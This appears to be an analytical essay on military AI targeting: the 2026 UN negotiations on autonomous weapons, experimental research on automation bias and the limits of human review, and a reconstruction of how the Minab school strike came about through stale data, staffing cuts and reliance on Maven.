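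The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records governments' positions. Panama asked for a new protocol with both prohibitions and regulations. Austria feared that without legal clarity each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but would accept one that also had non-binding parts. Shortly before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

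### The case against a treaty

At the same meeting, Russia said international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. Its delegate agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. He also said, without giving evidence, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

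The United States delegate was less blunt and wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the November conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news site Jurist. India worried that rules might stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Turkey objected to treating the talks as a step towards a binding agreement and didn't want the text read as requiring constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript of the experts' final session.

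Both sides agree that existing law applies, so Russia's first point does little to settle whether that law is specific enough. States adopted the five protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which cover particular kinds of weapon, even though the general law of war already applied to those weapons. A commander can follow a rule like "do not use this against people" far more easily than a duty to avoid excessive harm.

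The American request for time is more reasonable, since a rule that describes today's technology badly could soon be useless. But the experts had already been meeting for years, and armed forces are going ahead before they finish.

Verification may be the more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count mines, but a drone that needs a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. A treaty could still require records and reviews, and it would make open violations more embarrassing, but it would probably do less to stop secret ones.

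### The November 2026 conference

The experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria supported the text but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

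States then had to decide what to do with the text. In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, presented the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls.

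The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It works by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the final night. Løvold supports a treaty, but the sequence of drafts largely speaks for itself:

| Draft | What states would do |
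|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

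Russia had objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

Under the mandate that states adopted, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, so the end of the mandate in 2028 is not a deadline for a treaty. Because the group works by consensus, the United States or Russia can still block a binding result at the end.

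Many states supported binding rules, but the exact number is hard to establish. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave that count midway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) puts the number at around 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

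The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. One diplomat whose country supports new laws told reporters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are precedents. Both came from outside this convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A separate treaty could be stricter and quicker, but it would probably lack the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. That argument has been harder to make since November, because the majority, by staying, has lost even the word "negotiate".

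### Software that only recommends

Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what an agreement would mean for "the challenges of algorithmic warfare". An agreement would mean very little for tools like the one on Adler's desk.

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that proposes a target and leaves the attack to people falls outside that description because it doesn't engage anything.

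The September report's description still depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, as the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains in the United Nations transcript. Much as in the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can fall outside the description if people have chosen the particular group it attacks, but naming only a category of target doesn't exclude it.

The emphasis on capability could mean that some systems that now have a person in the loop count as autonomous weapons. Suppose the software at a headquarters can both find targets and send armed drones to attack them, but staff always leave the approval step switched on. On the chair's reading, it would probably still be an autonomous weapon, because it could attack without their approval.

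Even for the weapons it covers, the report leaves out much that matters for agents. France listed several subjects for further work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The lack of such limits is a large gap because the agents Davidovic describes reorder their tasks as they go. Davidovic thinks the negotiators drafted the text with more predictable systems in mind.

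Amoroso and colleagues wanted a treaty to cover decision-support systems as well, but the new mandate doesn't mention them. A government could probably keep its targeting software outside any such agreement by separating it from the weapons and having an officer type in the coordinates, even if that officer, like Brandt, had only 20 seconds for each set.

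## Can the person who approves catch the machine's errors?

When software only recommends, an officer's check may be the last safeguard before a strike. How much protection it gives depends on how many of the software's mistakes the officer notices and how many good recommendations the officer rejects. Psychologists have studied both for decades, though mostly with students and pilots.

### Following a wrong instruction

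In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published one of the best-known experiments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that displayed messages about these events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid displayed 88 correct messages and six wrong ones, and displayed nothing for the other six.

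According to Aviation Today (2000), students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong messages, and the students using it followed 65 per cent of them, although their instruments contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still helped on average. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They did better than the others when it worked and much worse when it failed. They also underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. People can evidently know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check for them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors.

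Professional experience didn't solve the problem. In a simulator, nearly all the pilots in one group shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs they could check. Aviation Today reports that the same pilots later told the experimenters that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that they were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. This weakens the rule that Brandt should record a reason for each approval, because he could write "launch tubes visible" in good faith without having seen any.

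### Cadets and the public

The military evidence is more recent. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

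People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI might make Brandt trust the software more.

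But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so the curve shows how much people relied on AI, not whether they were right to. The participants also did poorly in the practice rounds, getting just over half right, about as many as they would have by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed AI advice to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups,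 the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading as a measure of distrust. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, which is roughly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

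The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not explain it. They took the test three years after the public did, and they identified the aircraft correctly in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but not for all the other differences between West Point cadets and the public. The result also may not apply to serving officers who have to get through 400 targets by morning.

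The cadets in the test gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Adler and Brandt see the software's proposal first. Skitka's students, who had the message on the screen while they were busy with a joystick, followed wrong messages about eight times as often as the cadets did. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the order alone, but answering first is easy to try. Adler could look at the image and write down what she thinks the building is before the screen shows her the software's answer.

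### Which remedies worked

Skitka tested several obvious remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's messages and others that they must, while a third group also heard about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every message.

| Remedy | Wrong messages followed | Unannounced events missed |
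|---|---|---|
| A second person | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| An order to check every message | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The word "Verify" on the screen | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Training about automation bias | Fell from 64 to 43 per cent | No clear effect |

Training about automation bias was the only measure that worked, and students who had it still followed more than 40% of the wrong messages. Adding a second person did not help, which should concern armed forces that rely on two signatures. The co-pilots in Skitka's pairs had to solve arithmetic problems as well as monitor the flight, but a second officer at a headquarters would probably be busy too.

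None of the remedies helped people notice problems the aid didn't report. Missing these could be the more dangerous kind of error in targeting, because software may correctly report lorries at a warehouse and display nothing about the families next door. With only a general warning to be sceptical, Brandt wouldn't know where to look for them. A fixed question such as "Who lives within 100 metres, and when did somebody last check?" might help more, though Skitka didn't test one.

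Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The study gives little support to the hope that Brandt will check better because his name is in the log.

Kahn and colleagues summarise reviews of civilian research, which favour designs that make people verify the output independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. The reviews also found that people are more likely to miss an aid's mistakes when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, although there will be fewer of them.

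In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require it. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm acceptable by giving the impression that somebody will correct it. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show evidence that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit the evidence to public review. Public review is difficult for secret targeting software, but a headquarters can still test whether its officers catch the software's errors before relying on them to do so.

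### How many wrong targets get through

A simple calculation shows what such a test should measure. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. The figures are only an illustration and don't describe any real system:

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | Targets approved | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
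| Catches 20% of errors, rejects nothing good | 20 | 0 | 980 | 80 (8.2%) |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of good proposals | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| Rejects one proposal in five at random | 20 | 180 | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The first reviewer makes little difference, although an official could truthfully report that a person had examined every target. The second removes most of the danger but also rejects 45 real targets. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what those 45 would have done if left alone.

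The reviewer who rejects at random refuses far more proposals than either of the others but doesn't change the error rate. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that a headquarters is careful. Brandt could also check every proposal properly and still reject few, since the software may be very good. Any assessment of their oversight has to check whether the rejected proposals were the wrong ones.

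A headquarters could test whether officers catch the machine's errors by mixing in some proposals that it knows to be false. Airport security already does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Someone would have to make sure that nobody could attack the false targets, but the commander would learn how many errors the officers catch at their usual pace.

Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on where the error lies. If the software mistakes a bakery for a rocket store in a good photograph, a careful officer can look at the photograph and see the mistake. If the database lists the bakery as a rocket store, the record, the map and the score may all agree because they all come from the same mistake. An officer who sees only the machine's own data will catch almost none of the errors in it, whether the review lasts 20 seconds or two hours, and a second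 reviewer with the same data will not catch many more. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the officer rejects only one of them, 99 of the 999 approved targets are wrong, or 9.9 per cent.

### Enough people to do the checking

Checking the machine's output against other evidence takes time and people. Suppose a force wants to attack 1,000 targets within 24 hours, roughly the number American forces hit on the first day of the Iran war. If two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on every target, the reviews take 1,000 hours. That requires about 42 people working nonstop for the full 24 hours, or 125 people each working one eight-hour shift. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could finish the list in about five and a half hours.

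Preparation makes the careful version much easier. Reviewers could examine 800 of the targets in the weeks before. On the day, two people would each spend five minutes per target confirming that nothing had changed, which would take about 133 hours in total. Full reviews of the other 200 would take 200 hours, so about 14 people at a time could do all the work that day. The people doing the five-minute checks would have to catch whatever had changed since the full review.

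### When people overrule a machine that is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew had reason to be afraid, because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark a year earlier.

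In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A British inquiry found that, in the first case, the system had classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

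The Patriot and Vincennes crews both fired on weaker evidence than they thought they had, so the two cases don't support opposite conclusions about human judgement. For planned strikes, a headquarters could require the officer and the software's data to agree before an attack, and stop it if either gave serious reason for doubt. Under this rule, the Vincennes crew would have held fire because the recorded climb contradicted the attack they feared. The Patriot crew would have needed some evidence of their own that the Tornado was a missile. But a ship or base that waits for agreement may be hit by a real missile, as the Stark was, so the rule is better suited to planned strikes on targets such as warehouses than to air defence.

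A machine can also be right about what it detects and still help cause a wrongful attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, a village in Syria. Software from Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software was right that there was a vehicle, and the error was in judging who was inside it.

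### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns the Israeli system Lavender. An anonymous source described checking each of its proposals for about 20 seconds, mainly to see that the target was a man. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972 Magazine's description of the staff as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli army denied this account, telling the Guardian in 2024 that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

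Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account, but for a different reason. Relying on later Washington Post reporting, they say in a footnote that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over whether analysts in Gaza independently examined targets. A rule requiring them to do so doesn't prove that they did, and one source's description of his own work doesn't establish what everyone else did. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) conclude that speed, volume and incentives undermined formal approval in Gaza. They cite a legal scholar's figure that about 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate, but this figure probably comes from the same press reports, so it doesn't confirm them.

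If the description of the 20-second check is accurate, however, reviewers confirmed only that the target was male, which catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. A man with the same name as a militant, or with a militant's old telephone, would pass every time. Such a review would leave the reported error rate of about 10 per cent almost unchanged. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the choice of confidence level, which the reviewers didn't make, mattered more than their approval of each target.

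### A Chinese ship and a false report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI and had misidentified the cargo. Four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces were preparing to intercept the ship (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one source believed that the incident "almost started a war".

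Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public account doesn't explain how the analyst used AI, so the cause could also be a badly worded question or ordinary carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

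Unlike Brandt, who knows that software made the proposal on his screen, the planners received a colleague's report, and it is unclear from the public account whether it mentioned AI. Training them about automation bias would have helped little if they didn't know AI was involved. A report should therefore include a note of which statements came from AI and what the analyst checked, and any summary of the report should keep that note.

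Somebody caught this error before the boarding. How they caught it isn't public, so it's unclear whether the military has a check that works or was lucky.

### When doubt prevented harm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of a person who caught a machine's error. In September 1983 a computerised warning system reported American missile launches, and Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would have begun with far more than the five missiles on his screen, and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

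Four years earlier, computers at the North American air defence command had displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm ended within minutes.

In both cases, people could compare the warning with information that the faulty system hadn't produced. Petrov had the radar and his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. The American officers had their own sensor stations. Skitka's students also had reliable instruments, but most of them still followed most of the wrong messages. Independent evidence therefore makes it possible for people to catch an error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

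It also helped Petrov that a surprise nuclear attack was very unlikely on any given night. A single alarm was much more likely to be a fault than the start of a war, so doubt was sensible. Brandt's position is harder because, if nine proposals in ten are correct, an officer who doubts one at random will usually be wrong, and each time he is wrong, he learns to approve the next one. Petrov's case shows that a person can stop a catastrophe under good conditions, but not how often an officer will notice the fourth bad target in a list of 40.

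### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Whether human review works across a whole campaign is harder to study. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines one of the first places where American forces used AI to help find targets. Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts:

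| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Documented deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that could easily be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

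The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of these deaths. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without any AI. Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster, so it may also have contributed to the deaths by helping to increase the number of strikes.

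The counts have limits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the records don't all come from one organisation. The American military's figures are far lower. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, The Intercept (2020) reported.

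Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against the claim that the Somali campaign proves AI makes war safer, but the software may still have prevented some deaths, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement. In unfamiliar terrain, early versions of Maven's software detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, which Bot Mutiny cites. Nobody has said whether those figures apply to Somalia.

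The study also can't show how well people checked the software's output. Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw and which proposals the reviewer rejected. The Pentagon rarely discloses even which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior technology official at Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify them, according to Airwars. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in those strikes. Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been used, and it can't count the errors its officers caught if it doesn't know which strikes relied on the software.

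## Where the decisions went wrong in the Minab school strike

Journalists have found out a lot about the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, mostly from anonymous officials. American records still listed the building as military years after it had become a school. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day of the war.

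### A school in the target database

The building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. It was separated from the base more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area by 2017 (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

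The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's main target database, so the note never reached the people who prepared the strike. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". An expiry date on each entry would not have helped if a reviewer could renew the entry without examining the building again.

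The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors reported long-standing problems in 2020. Minab was not an isolated case, since The Decoder reports that some of the target data American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, did not address them directly, and a spokesperson instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

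The age of the imagery may explain less of the mistake than it seems to. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school's entrances and play area were already there, so a careful look at even the old image might have raised doubts.

Two other safeguards could have caught the error. One was the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. He said Hegseth's cuts to the center stopped its work on updating the list.

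The other was target vetting, which American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A commander who requested vetting only for targets that looked risky might not have requested it for the Minab school, because the database listed the school as part of a naval base.

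### The first day of the war

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace reduced the time for further checks. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended first-day target. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

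Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Torpey notes that it isn't clear why they expected this. Skitka's students made a similar mistake when they missed events their aid had failed to announce. But their aid was meant to announce those events, and nobody has shown that Maven was meant to catch stale records at the time.

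Few people were left whose main job was to look for civilians. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and civilian harm teams across the department had lost about 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It's hard to know whether a full team would have found the school. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a day, but they could have worked through the list in the preceding months, and searching a public map takes only a few minutes per building.

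The most damaging allegation comes from CNN's sources, who said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen repeats the allegation in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* and adds that two of the sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

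28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing. The Associated Press describes a father who collected his son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions.

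### How many people died

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, though the Associated Press could not verify the number. The mission, which also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ:

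| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 157 identified, and up to 168 in total | 123 of those identified |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 in CNN's version | 168 in CNN's version |

*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's total includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child, although many news reports call the building a girls' school. Airwars' count of 157 is a good minimum because the group spent months matching names to open sources.

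Most of the higher tolls date from the first weeks. The Associated Press reports that state media put the total at 168, while CNN reports 168 children and 14 adults. That confusion may explain why Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180 in May.

### People, process or software

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said analysts missed changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March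 also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

The error did begin with people, who had misclassified the building long before anyone entered it into Maven. But an AI that compares targets with public maps might have found the school, and the AI that Central Command was using recommended it for attack. Six months after Semafor's article appeared, Bloomberg's sources described staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records, an expectation that can make people less likely to find their own errors.

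In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) blames a flawed process for choosing targets and leaders who scrapped practices meant to prevent such mistakes. She thinks the argument over AI misses these causes. According to a study she cites, misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so the problem is older than Maven. She expects AI to make the problem worse by spreading bad data faster and making people overconfident, and she doubts that a human in the loop would solve it.

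Her least reliable example is the Vincennes. She writes that the ship's combat system labelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it, but Kahn and colleagues describe the reverse. Her argument about Minab doesn't depend on this example. Her account fits the known facts best, partly because a "process" includes both the people and the software, but for the same reason it doesn't establish how much difference the software made.

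The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Their account deserves weight because they were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, but they were anonymous and outsiders can't check what they said against the report.

Maven's presence alone is weak evidence that it caused the mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it would probably have been involved in any mistaken strike, whatever the cause. Better evidence would be that staff skipped a check because they believed Maven had done it.

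Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This is a fair defence if Maven did what the Pentagon had ordered. But somebody still decided, or failed to consider, whether a system that recommends targets should check the age of its sources. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, offers a likely reason in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don’t get them".

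The Minab site came from a database, so Maven didn't have to recognise anything in a picture to recommend it. This makes Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, which Air Force Times reports as about 60 per cent compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, less relevant than it looks. No public evidence connects the Minab entry to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is included in Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Times's report says it does not directly create targets.

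I think the disagreement is about what would have happened without Maven. The building was already on file as part of a base, so a slower campaign might have hit it too, perhaps on a different day and perhaps when it was empty. Maven may have contributed by making such a long first-day target list practical and by giving staff the false impression that the list had been checked. Both are plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

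### Who could have stopped the strike

The decisions that led to the strike stretch over at least seven years:

| Decision | Who could have acted | What they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record the changes at the site in 2019 | The analyst | A way to correct or block the target entry |
| Confirm the site as military in later reviews | The reviewers | The analyst's note and a duty to look afresh |
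| Keep separate databases while MARS ran late | Pentagon and intelligence officials | A temporary link between the tools |
| Cut the civilian harm staff | Hegseth | A willingness to keep them |
| Rely on Maven to catch old records | Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office | A trial using records they knew to be wrong |
| Use intelligence marked as out of date | Senior commanders | A willingness to delay or drop targets |
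| Recheck targets in the last day or two | The final reviewers | A current image, an older one and a public map |
| Approve the strike | The approving commander | Evidence from outside the database |

The analyst knew that the site had changed but couldn't remove it from the list. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the analyst had epistemic access but no causal power. The approving commander could remove the site but may not have known that it was a school, and so may have lacked epistemic access.

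Albergotti's sources describe a last check 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people confirm that targets are legitimate. They can ask for software that detects changes by comparing images pixel by pixel, but only if they notice something odd. Without an older photograph for comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the Minab entry and ask for the software.

If CNN's account is right, the senior commanders had the best chance to prevent the strike. They had the power to hold back targets, and the warnings gave them a reason to use it even if they didn't know that this particular building was a school.

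The warnings may have applied to so many targets that heeding all of them would have crippled the opening attack, though no public account gives the number. Even so, the commanders could have checked the flagged buildings against public maps before the war, starting with those in towns, and postponed strikes on any they had no time to check. A building can't drive away like a rocket launcher, although delay may give the people and equipment inside time to leave. Striking the buildings unchecked is much harder to defend if the only gain was a longer target list for the first day.

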